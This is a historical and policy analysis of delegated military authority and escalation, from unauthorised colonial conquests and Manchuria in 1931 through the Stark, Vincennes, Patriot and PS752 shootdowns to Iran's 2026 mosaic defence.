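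The true share of such gains may be higher, because leaders who have lost control of their agents have a reason to hide it, and because historians often write that "Britain" or "Russia" took a place without saying who decided to. But the pattern belongs largely to the colonial era. British and French agents were responsible for 39 of the 55 cases, 24 of the 55 took place in sub-Saharan Africa, and the last dates from 1932. Anderson cites data from Dan Altman and Melissa Lee suggesting that armed forces may have lacked civilian orders in about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950. One example is the Ecuadorian deployment that helped start the Cenepa War with Peru in 1995.

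### Telegraphs and distance

If slow communication lets agents act alone, unauthorised gains should be less common where the capital could send a telegram. Anderson checked whether each territory had a station on the global telegraph network when a great power took it. His figures imply the following counts.

| Territory when taken | Gained without approval | Gained with approval | Share without approval |
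|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station | 10 | 121 | 8% |
| No telegraph station | 45 | 75 | 38% |

The telegraph spread over time and reached nearby places before distant ones, so Anderson adjusted for the year, the distance from the capital, whether a wider war was under way, and several features of the expanding state. A telegraph station still lowered the probability that a gain was unauthorised by about 23 percentage points. Unauthorised gains were on average about 1,500 kilometres further from the capital than authorised ones, but distance made no detectable difference once the other factors were accounted for. Whether the great power was a democracy made no detectable difference either.

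The telegraph seems to have mattered because it let leaders supervise their agents, but the statistics cannot prove this. Governments may have built stations mostly in places they already watched closely, in which case a station's presence partly reflects that attention. The ten exceptions show that a working cable did not always stop agents from acting ahead of their governments.

### Why governments kept what they had not ordered

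Once an agent has seized territory, most of the resources needed for the conquest have already been spent, and the government has only to decide whether to give the territory back. Anderson adds that the public or the elite may rally to the officers, and that withdrawing can look like a national humiliation. Leaders tend to give up the territory only when they expect serious trouble from another power.

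France twice had to decide whether to keep territory that an officer had taken without authority in Tonkin, now northern Vietnam. François Garnier claimed the region in 1873, and after his death the French government returned it because it feared how Germany and Britain would react. Henri Rivière also seized territory there in 1882. This time French leaders expected little danger and kept it, but they had misjudged China, and a war followed. Rivière's disobedience made the war possible, and the government's decision to keep his conquest also helped cause it.

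Across the whole dataset, 9 per cent of geopolitically risky gains were unauthorised, compared with 32 per cent of the less risky ones. Anderson could include only gains that governments kept, so this difference does not show that local commanders avoid risk. For example, agents might seize 50 risky and 50 safe territories without orders, and their governments might keep 10 of the risky ones and 40 of the safe ones. A count of the territories kept would then include four times as many safe seizures as risky ones, although the agents had shown no preference. Anderson acknowledges this limit and examines failed seizures in case studies.

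### Manchuria, 1931

Japan's conquest of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, is the largest case in which officers acted against a government that could reach them by telegram. Japan had leased a peninsula and run a railway there since defeating Russia in 1905, and the Kwantung Army, a force of about 10,400 men, guarded both. Two of the army's staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted Japan to take the whole region. Ishiwara expected an eventual war with the United States and thought Japan would need Manchuria's resources to fight it. The cabinet of Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro preferred to negotiate with China.

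According to Anderson, the two officers planned a series of operations, each of which would trigger the next, so that the invasion would be hard to stop once it had begun. Ishiwara said in May 1931 that the army could use a plot to create an occasion for war and "force the nation to go along".

Rumours of the plot had reached Tokyo by August. The emperor questioned the war minister, Minami Jiro, about discipline on 11 September, and four days later a consul in Manchuria reported that the army was assembling troops and munitions. The War Ministry sent a general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to stop any plot. An accomplice at army headquarters cabled a warning to the plotters, who brought the attack forward from 27 September to the 18th, the day Tatekawa was due. Itagaki had Tatekawa taken to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out.

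At 10:20 that night a Kwantung Army lieutenant set off an explosion on the Japanese railway near the city of Mukden. The plotters blamed Chinese soldiers, and Japanese troops attacked a barracks that held as many as 10,000 men. The local Chinese ruler, Zhang Xueliang, had ordered his forces not to resist, and the barracks fell within hours.

The cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting. Minami sent the order at six that evening, almost twenty hours after the explosion. By then the army already held Mukden and Changchun, the city at the northern end of the railway. On 23 September the cabinet told the army to stay out of northern Manchuria. The cabinet prevented an attack on Harbin that month, but the army took two northern cities anyway, Tsitsihar in November and Harbin in February.

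Diplomacy also fell behind the fighting. The Chinese minister T. V. Soong proposed a settlement while both sides still regarded the dispute as a local clash. According to *Sino-Japanese Peace Negotiations over the Mukden Incident*, the fighting had spread across Manchuria by the time the Japanese foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, accepted, so Soong withdrew the offer.

The army received its orders and disobeyed them, so faster communication would probably not have saved the cabinet's policy. Under the Japanese constitution, the armed forces answered to the emperor, not to the cabinet, and field staffs had a traditional right to plan and run their own operations. The army also had to approve the army minister, whose resignation could bring down the government. Most of what Tokyo knew about events in Manchuria came from the Kwantung Army or from people who relied on it. The day after the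 attack, Wakatsuki told a court official that he was "quite powerless to restrain the military".

The quick victories made the conquest popular. Newspapers supported the army, officers plotted a coup in October and planned to murder Wakatsuki and Shidehara, and rumours spread that the Kwantung Army might break away from Japan. The cabinet's strongest argument had been that the Soviet Union or the Western powers might retaliate, and that argument weakened each week they did not. Britain and the United States knew within days that Tokyo had lost control of its army, which Anderson thinks softened their response. Their restraint avoided a wider war in 1931, but it removed the main danger that might have persuaded Japan to withdraw.

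Wakatsuki's government fell in December. His successor, Inukai Tsuyoshi, took a harder line on Manchuria but also tried to restore discipline, and young officers killed him in May 1932. By then the army had set up a puppet state, Manchukuo. Itagaki rose to general and Ishiwara to lieutenant general, so other officers could see that successful disobedience did not harm a career.

Italy's government faced similar pressure in 1919, when the writer Gabriele D'Annunzio and mutinous troops seized the Adriatic port of Fiume. The seizure was popular at home, but Italy's wartime allies refused to accept it, and the government gave the city up. This case and the Japanese one support Anderson's view that other powers' reactions largely determine whether a government keeps such a gain. But fear of their own officers probably also influenced the Japanese ministers, and two cases are too few to separate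 these causes.

### Does short decision time make crises more violent?

The Manchurian plotters chose a fast attack so that Tokyo would have no time to intervene. Their plan therefore caused both the speed and the violence, which shows why it is hard to measure the effect of decision time by counting crises. The obvious source for such a count is the International Crisis Behavior dataset, an academic catalogue of crises since the end of the First World War that records both response times and levels of violence. If short crises in the dataset were more violent than long ones, the lack of time might be the reason, but leaders may also have had little time because an attack was already coming.

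In an invented example of 200 crises, half are dangerous from the start because one side is preparing to attack. Fighting breaks out in 60 per cent of the dangerous crises and 10 per cent of the others, however long leaders have to respond.

| | Short decision time | Long decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous from the start | 80 crises, 48 violent | 20 crises, 12 violent |
| Not dangerous at first | 20 crises, 2 violent | 80 crises, 8 violent |
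| All crises | 100 crises, 50 violent | 100 crises, 20 violent |

Short crises are two and a half times as likely to turn violent as longer ones, but giving leaders more time would not prevent any fighting. Researchers could avoid mistaking this correlation for causation by comparing crises that were equally dangerous at the start, but they would have to judge that danger without using the outcome. The dataset also counts a dispute as a crisis only if leaders believed their time to respond was limited, so it omits disputes in which nobody felt time pressure.

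Counts of delegation have the same weakness, because the risk of war may affect how much governments delegate. They may give commanders more freedom when they expect an attack, which would make delegation look dangerous, or keep tighter control when they fear a war, which would make central control look dangerous.

### Bouchard's eight cases as a count

Bouchard's eight cases are far too few for statistics, but he knew each one well enough to ask whether commanders had acted against their leaders' aims. He found no decoupling in the Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, so it occurred in at most seven of the eight cases. Decoupling did not lead to wider fighting in any of them, but the sample is too small to show that the risk is low.

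Bouchard also describes how much control Washington kept in each of the four crises among his cases.

| Crisis | What Washington controlled | What it left to commanders | How closely the two sides' forces reacted to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Nuclear weapons; strikes on the mainland if there was time to consult the president | Most naval operations | Closely, but both sides avoided clashes |
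| Cuba, 1962 | Boarding of ships; retaliation against Cuban air defences | Less sensitive operations | Closely, but both sides held back |
| Arab-Israeli war, 1967 | The fleet's movements and its distance from the coasts | Responses to Soviet ships, under standing orders | Closely |
| Arab-Israeli war, 1973 | The exact areas where the fleet operated | Responses to Soviet ships, under standing orders | More closely than in any earlier US-Soviet crisis |

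In these four crises, encounters at sea were no safer when Washington exercised tighter control. The White House directed the fleet's movements much more closely in 1973 than in 1967, yet the 1973 confrontation was more dangerous. The position and behaviour of the Soviet ships seem to have affected the danger more than how much authority American captains held.

### Military culture

Cases with similar delegation can therefore end differently, and one possible reason is that armed forces differ in what they believe about war. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, studied three kinds of warfare that governments had condemned between the world wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of non-military targets, and poison gas. Britain and Germany both wanted limits on all three when the war began. The limits on submarine warfare broke down soon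 after fighting started and those on bombing broke down later, but neither country used gas, although both had prepared for it. Accidents and unintended incidents occurred in all three, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves.

Legro argues that three established explanations of inadvertent escalation do not predict these outcomes well: the unavoidable confusion of war, the security dilemma, and the general tendency of military organisations to seek freedom of action and take the offensive. He argues instead that a service's culture, meaning its beliefs about the best way to fight, determines how it responds to an accident. If the forbidden weapon suits the service's preferred way of fighting, officers stress the enemy's guilt and the advantages of responding in kind. If it does not, they accept that the incident was an accident, play down information that might encourage escalation,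 and try to reassure the other side.

This helps to explain why one unit's mistake may end in an apology or in a campaign. Legro also acknowledges that governments sometimes escalated on purpose, and he lists fear of retaliation among the reasons states hold back. That fear is an obvious alternative explanation for the restraint over gas. Culture is a convincing explanation only when a researcher can identify it from training and plans that predate the incident. Otherwise, any service that escalated could seem in hindsight to have had an aggressive culture.

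### Too much supervision or too little

A rival explanation is that the main fault lies with political leaders in the capital. *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command* (Lamb, 2020), a study from the US National Defense University, reviewed civilian oversight of American military operations since the Second World War. It concluded that too little oversight was "more injurious by far" to strategic results than too much interference. Lamb argues, for example, that leaders supervised the American intervention in Somalia too loosely, and that commentators have misread it as a warning against interference. However, the study measures strategic success, and an operation can fail without escalating or succeed by escalating.

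Both explanations fit Manchuria, since the Kwantung Army believed in conquest and nobody in Tokyo could control it. The case of the American fleet in the Mediterranean in 1967 distinguishes between them better. President Johnson's government gave the fleet little detailed guidance, and when Soviet ships severely harassed the carrier USS America on 8 June, the fleet's commanders followed the navy's standing policy for such encounters. No fighting broke out, although the commanders were loosely supervised. This favours Legro's explanation, because the navy's habits and rules restrained them in place of close supervision. But the government had written or approved some of those rules, so there was some civilian oversight.

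Matthews (1998), a retired army colonel, argues against political interference in military operations in *The Political-Military Rivalry for Operational Control in U.S. Military Actions*. He describes how the White House set the number of helicopters and flights for the evacuation of Saigon in April 1975. When about six more flights were needed, an order in the president's name limited the rest of the evacuation to Americans, leaving 420 people behind at the embassy. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who was directing the operation, said he learned of them only twenty years later, from a television documentary. Lamb thinks leaders should overrule a subordinate only when their wider view shows them something the subordinate cannot see. This order would fail that test too, because the officers in Saigon knew the fact that mattered.

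Some stories of interference are probably exaggerated, as Lamb claims. Matthews quotes a senior military insider who recalled a telephone line from the defence secretary's office to the deck of a destroyer during the Cuban blockade. But Bouchard found that presidential orders went through the chain of command, and that neither Kennedy nor McNamara gave orders directly to ships at sea.

In Korea in 1976, a commander limited central control even with the president's representative in the room. On 18 August North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over trimming a tree in the demilitarised zone. Three days later American and South Korean troops went back to cut the tree down. At about four in the morning, before the operation began, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, tried to take the telephone from General Richard Stilwell, who was speaking to the task force commander.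 Stilwell held on to it, according to his chief of staff, whose recollection Matthews quotes. He then offered to relay any questions the president had, so Washington's supervision still passed through him.

The troops felled the tree without a fight. Close political attention may have helped, but the United States had also chosen the time and place and had three days to prepare, while a captain facing an unidentified aircraft may have six minutes. Officials in Washington watched the operation closely because they knew it could start a war. Presidents rarely supervise routine patrols this way, so it is hard to compare the results of close control with those of delegation.

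## Attacks and shootdowns decided in minutes

The captain of the frigate USS Stark had authority to fire on a threatening aircraft without asking permission. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft attacked his ship in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not fire, and 37 sailors died. Less than fourteen months later, also in the Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Both crews had only minutes to decide, and investigators later used recordings, logs and testimony to work out what each crew could have known at each moment.

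### USS Stark, 1987

Iraq was at war with Iran, and its aircraft flew down the Gulf to attack ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, they had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them an American warship. The United States favored Iraq, so American crews saw these flights as routine.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his report with the opinions blacked out. The rules of engagement quoted in the report gave commanders both the right and the duty to defend themselves, and stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". Crews were to ask an unknown aircraft to identify itself, then warn it, then take stronger steps. Staff officers had told the Stark's officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a serious danger.

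At about 8:15 p.m. Captain Glenn Brindel told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who was in charge of the Stark's combat information centre, to keep a close eye on an Iraqi aircraft heading south. At 9:03, when the aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send the standard warning. Moncrief, who had heard that the aircraft would pass four miles from the ship, told him to wait. At 9:05 the aircraft turned towards the Stark, and nobody in the centre noticed. The pilot launched his first missile at 9:07. The crew sent its first radio warning at 9:08, and the missile hit at 9:09. A second missile struck 20 to 30 seconds later.

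The crew therefore had about six minutes from the operator's request to the first impact. Their radar was tracking the aircraft correctly, but they had misjudged what it would do. A lookout saw the launch but took it for something on the surface of the sea, and his later shout of "missile inbound" never reached Moncrief. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the operator of the radar-detection equipment had turned off its audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him, which is a foreseeable response to frequent false alarms.

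The crew was also not ready to fire. The technician who operated the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles, had gone to the toilet, and the gun stayed on standby. Nobody was operating the weapons control console. The ship's second-in-command, who had dropped in on administrative business, was sitting there, and an officer who came to take over had to ask him to get up. Brindel believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his officers did.

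Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had met a similar aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself when he was 39 miles away, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. Moncrief could have taken the same steps without risking an attack on a friendly aircraft, because none of them involved firing. The Coontz's crew did not have to decide whether to shoot, however, because the pilot never turned towards the ship.

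According to the U.S. Naval Institute, commanders in the Gulf worried about embarrassing incidents, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft, and this made crews slow to see a threat: "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." Sharp blamed the ship more directly. He concluded that the Stark's weapons, properly used, could have defended it before it took the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

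The Iraqi pilot was probably acting on delegated authority too. Iraq considered any ship hostile if it was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign shipping. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the pilot was sure his target was inside that zone. American officials said tracking data placed the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it, and the Navy's investigation placed the ship 20 miles outside. If the Iraqi account is true, the pilot followed the rule but was wrong about his target's position.

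Iraq promptly apologised, and the United States did not retaliate. *USS Stark incident*, an encyclopaedia article, reports that the crew of an American radar aircraft asked a Saudi air base to intercept the Iraqi jet, but the controllers there had no authority to send fighters. If that is right, a lack of delegated authority may have prevented a second clash while Iraq's intentions were still unclear.

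### From one error to the other

Within four days of the Stark incident, the message to American warships in the Gulf was "defend yourselves", according to The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987). Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the ships, said that the rules of engagement had not changed and that his ships were not there to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately. The Navy later revised the rules. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, explained that under the new version commanders did not have to be shot at before responding.

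The old rules had already allowed this, so the main change was what the Navy expected of its captains. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* reported that Sharp had recommended a court-martial for Brindel. The paper's *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy eventually reprimanded Brindel and Moncrief and that both left the service. Every captain sent to the Gulf afterwards knew that waiting too long could get people killed and end a career. Under the decision rule set out earlier, when waiting could do more harm, a smaller chance of attack is enough to justify firing.

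### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The official report, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), follows the next seven minutes almost second by second. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined radar tracking with weapons control, made this detail possible by recording what its sensors detected and which buttons many of the operators pressed.

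Captain Will Rogers had authority to defend his ship against an imminent attack, but he also consulted his superior. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, the Vincennes reported it to the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, as an approaching Iranian F-14 fighter and proposed to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed on condition that the crew warn the aircraft first. He had no live data link to the ship and could not check the identification, so he approved the proposal without adding any new information.

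Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing, because his crew had detected no fighter radar. He fired when it was about 10 miles away. According to Fogarty's report, Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
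|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Altitude | Rising throughout, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor | Away from the centre line that airliners normally followed |

The wrong identification probably began with the setting of the device that read aircraft identification signals. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device did not follow the aircraft automatically and stayed pointed at the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thinks unusual atmospheric conditions allowed it to pick up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced an F-14, and others repeated it.

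The operator checked a timetable of commercial flights, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, so the timetable did not settle whether the aircraft was an airliner. One officer stood up and told Rogers that it might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. By then a gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment were falling off the desks.

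The altitude reports are harder to explain. In the last minute before the launch, an operator called out with growing urgency that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen must have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude on a screen in front of him, but he trusted the operators. The large displays Rogers was watching could not show altitude. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

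Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's system, he might not have fired. The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and an attacker could fly in an air corridor or transmit a civilian code. If Crowe is right, almost no reading on the crew's screens could have ruled out an attack in time.

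A nearby ship, the frigate USS Sides, provides evidence against that view. It was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Two of the crew recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner carrying pilgrims, though the officer they said they told did not remember hearing this. The captain judged the aircraft no threat. His reasons included its course, the lack of fighter radar signals, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He knew as well as Rogers did what had happened to the Stark. His task was easier, though, because he was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at him.

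Fogarty lists the attack on the Stark among the factors behind Rogers's decision, which is direct evidence that fear of failing to fire in time contributed to the shootdown of an airliner. There were other pressures to fire. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. American ships had challenged 150 contacts by radio in the previous month, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners, so the aircraft they challenged were nearly always military. Around 1,800 commercial flights a week crossed the area, but crews rarely had reason to notice them.

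Some of the time pressure came from earlier decisions. According to ADST, the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters while it pursued the gunboats, although the ship claimed in its radio warnings to be in international waters. Rogers was at first prepared to break off, but changed his mind when the boats turned towards him. Without that fight, he could have given the aircraft most of his attention.

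Maclean's *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (2017) is an Australian study of military disasters, including the Vincennes shootdown. In its foreword, Charles Vandepeer writes that many critical failures came from decision-makers misreading things under their own control rather than misunderstanding the enemy. The Vincennes case fits this well, since the crew misread their own equipment.

The Navy punished nobody. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air defence officer, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised better displays and psychological testing for operators. Other captains could see that officers who had fired on an airliner kept their careers, while those who had failed to fire lost theirs. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting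 liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew queried its identification signal and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had authority to fire in self-defence and about one minute to decide.

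The battery was working on its own because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit, so it lacked a full picture of the aircraft around it. The classification criteria were also too broad, because they were written for missiles in general rather than the types Iraq had. The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

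On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its system had classified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit was in automatic mode, so the system fired without a further command once the crew made the launchers ready. The crew had the authority to stop the launch but apparently did not realise they needed to.

In its 2005 summary on Patriot performance, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust its software. Later experiments have tested this tendency to defer to machines, known as automation bias. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

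Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of an officer who did not trust an early-warning system. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellite data indicated the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov controlled no weapons and could not order a launch. His job was to judge whether the warning was genuine and report to his superiors, who would have informed the country's leaders. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and partly because ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov's decision kept a false report from reaching leaders who would have had only minutes to assess it. Popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war, though several other people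 would have had to believe the warning and act on it before one began.

### Flight PS752, 2020

An Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defence crews were expecting a counter-attack. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting human error.

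Iran's accident investigators said in their final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had moved their mobile launcher and failed to realign its radar, leaving it about 107 degrees out. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the target 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message did not reach the coordination centre. He fired 18 seconds later, without the approval his procedures required, and launched a second missile about half a minute after the first. An Iranian general had earlier said that the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

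Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, set up a forensic team that published *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* in June 2021. The team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, and concluded that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat and acted on his own. The two governments therefore agree on the central error. But the Canadian team called Iran's account misleading because Iran concentrated on the crew and said little about senior officials, who had put air defences on high alert and left the airspace open to airliners. Iran did not give the team access to its evidence, so the main evidence that the message failed is Iran's own account.

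By Iran's own account, the operator had no authority to fire, which makes this a rare case of unauthorised action. It also shows a weakness in requiring approval from above. The operator was required to wait, but he expected an attack at any moment and heard nothing from the centre, so he had to decide for himself whether waiting was too dangerous. The rule could have protected the airliner only if he had treated the silence as a refusal.

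### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

US officials had hours to check a reported attack in the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964. The attack had not happened, but President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes in response. On 2 August, he had not retaliated when North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer Maddox, partly because he thought a local commander might have acted without authority. Bouchard recounts that North Vietnam's naval headquarters had ordered preparations for battle early that morning. Johnson's charitable interpretation was probably wrong, but it helped to prevent escalation.

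North Vietnam had reasons to see the patrol as hostile. South Vietnamese crews were secretly raiding the North's coast in boats supplied by the US Navy. The Maddox passed two islands about a day and a half after one such raid. Two more raids took place during the night of 3 August, after the Maddox had returned with the Turner Joy. The two destroyers had orders to treat North Vietnamese forces "as belligerents from first detection" and to destroy any vessel that attacked them.

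Captain John Herrick, the commander at the scene, doubted the attack because freak weather effects on the radar and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reported contacts and torpedoes. He recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. About ten hours later, Johnson announced the air strikes on television.

Officials in Washington had prepared much of their response before the attack was reported. Bouchard notes that they had drafted a resolution for Congress in May and drawn up target lists by June. When the report came in, they only had to approve the plans, whereas checking the evidence would have taken time. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, also found in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001) that the agency's staff had passed on mainly the intercepts that supported the report of an attack and left out most of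 those that did not.

Central control did not prevent the error. Herrick's delegated authority allowed him to defend his ships but not to bomb North Vietnam. If he had been the one to decide whether to retaliate, there might well have been no air strikes.

### What leaders did next

Local errors seem to lead to wider fighting only when leaders decide to respond with force.

| Incident | Who could authorise firing | Time to decide | What leaders did next | Wider fighting? |
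|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Captain | About 6 minutes | Iraq apologised and the United States did not retaliate | No |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain; he also asked his superior | Under 4 minutes | The United States defended the captain; Iran did not attack American forces in reply | No |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Battery crew, in self-defence | About 1 minute | Two allies investigated | No |
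| PS752, 2020 | Coordination centre | Under 1 minute | Iran denied and then admitted the shootdown | No |
| Tonkin, 4 August 1964 | President, for the air strikes | Hours | Johnson ordered air strikes | Yes |

The number of deaths does not explain these outcomes. In April 1988 an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate, the USS Samuel B. Roberts, without killing anyone. The United States attacked two Iranian oil platforms, and in the battle that followed its forces sank or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a patrol boat. The United States had not retaliated when an Iraqi pilot killed 37 Americans. Washington wanted to support Iraq, which quickly apologised for what looked like a mistake, and was already confronting Iran.

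The Stark attack led the United States to increase its naval presence in the Gulf, mainly to protect shipping from Iran. That put more American ships near Iranian forces, and the two sides later clashed there. Considering only immediate retaliation therefore understates the effects a local error can have.

We cannot tell from these cases how often delegated decisions go wrong, because governments rarely hold formal investigations when nothing happens. The Coontz's encounter is on record only because the Stark was hit three days later. Fogarty's figures are a rare record of ordinary traffic, with 150 challenges in a month and no aircraft shot down. They also include a mistake on 8 June 1988, when a British Airways pilot obeyed an American warship's instruction to turn and came dangerously close to another airliner. An American embassy apologised, and few people would have heard of the incident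 without the later disaster.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet naval ships often manoeuvred within collision distance of each other, and their aircraft flew low over each other's decks. To reduce these dangerous encounters, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at its ships. It also banned shining searchlights on a ship's bridge, as an American aircraft had done to the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962.

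The agreement left each commander's authority unchanged but removed some of the signs he might mistake for an attack. If crews do not normally aim their weapons at each other, a captain who sees a launcher swing towards his ship has more reason to suspect an attack. The two navies also exchanged complaints through naval attachés and met each year to review incidents, so officers could settle most of them professionally rather than as diplomatic disputes.

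Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), judged that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement had worked. US Navy officials reported far fewer serious incidents by the early 1980s than in the late 1960s, and the two navies' annual meetings continued through years of poor relations. But the navies counted the incidents themselves, and relations were already improving when the two countries signed, so the agreement may not account for all of the decline.

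The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement faced its first serious test after only 17 months, when American and Soviet ships aimed weapons at each other during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Both navies evidently thought that the danger of a surprise attack outweighed their promise not to simulate one. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, although neither side fired. The agreement seems to have been better at preventing incidents caused by recklessness and misunderstanding than those caused by deliberate pressure or real fear of attack.

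Such rules also depend on knowing who the other side is. They could not have helped Rogers tell whether he was facing a fighter or an airliner, and Iran was not a party to them. The Vincennes had addressed its warnings to an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14", so the airliner's pilot might not have known they were meant for him even if he had been listening. As a more modest remedy, Fogarty recommended that future warnings quote the identification code the aircraft was transmitting, which its pilot would recognise.

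## Delegated command in Iran in 2026 and between India and Pakistan in 2025

The captains and battery crews in the earlier incidents had authority to fire in self-defence. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which protects the country's political system and answers to its supreme leader, delegated far more authority. It had prepared for years to let provincial commanders carry on a war if an enemy killed the leadership in Tehran. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the Guard's commander on the first day, according to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'*. Iran kept fighting, and the war was still not over in early December. India and Pakistan, whose leaders and headquarters survived, fought for four days in May 2025 and stopped on the day two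 generals spoke by telephone.

### How mosaic defence works

Iran's planners learned from the Iraqi army, which collapsed within about 26 days of the American invasion in March 2003. In *Mosaic Defence*, Mohan (2026), a retired Indian air vice marshal, explains that Iraqi units depended so heavily on Baghdad that organised resistance broke down once the Americans cut them off. General Mohammad Ali Jafari supervised the design of an alternative in 2005, and from about 2008 the Revolutionary Guard reorganised into 31 provincial commands. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) describes each unit as having its own intelligence, weapons stocks and command system. Provincial commanders can also call up the Basij, a volunteer militia. Senior posts have several successors named in advance.

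Each command also holds general instructions, so a commander who loses contact with Tehran already has authority to fight. This is predelegation on a very large scale with conventional weapons.

According to Carvalho and Rego's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026), the doctrine's designers had mainly a land invasion in mind. Local units would ambush an invader's supply lines from mountains and cities they knew. Fighting this way gives a commander little opportunity to involve another country, but a commander with long-range drones and missiles can do so within hours. Michael Connell, an American specialist on Iran's armed forces, had warned that decentralisation might cause unintended escalation, particularly in the Persian Gulf, according to Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel*.

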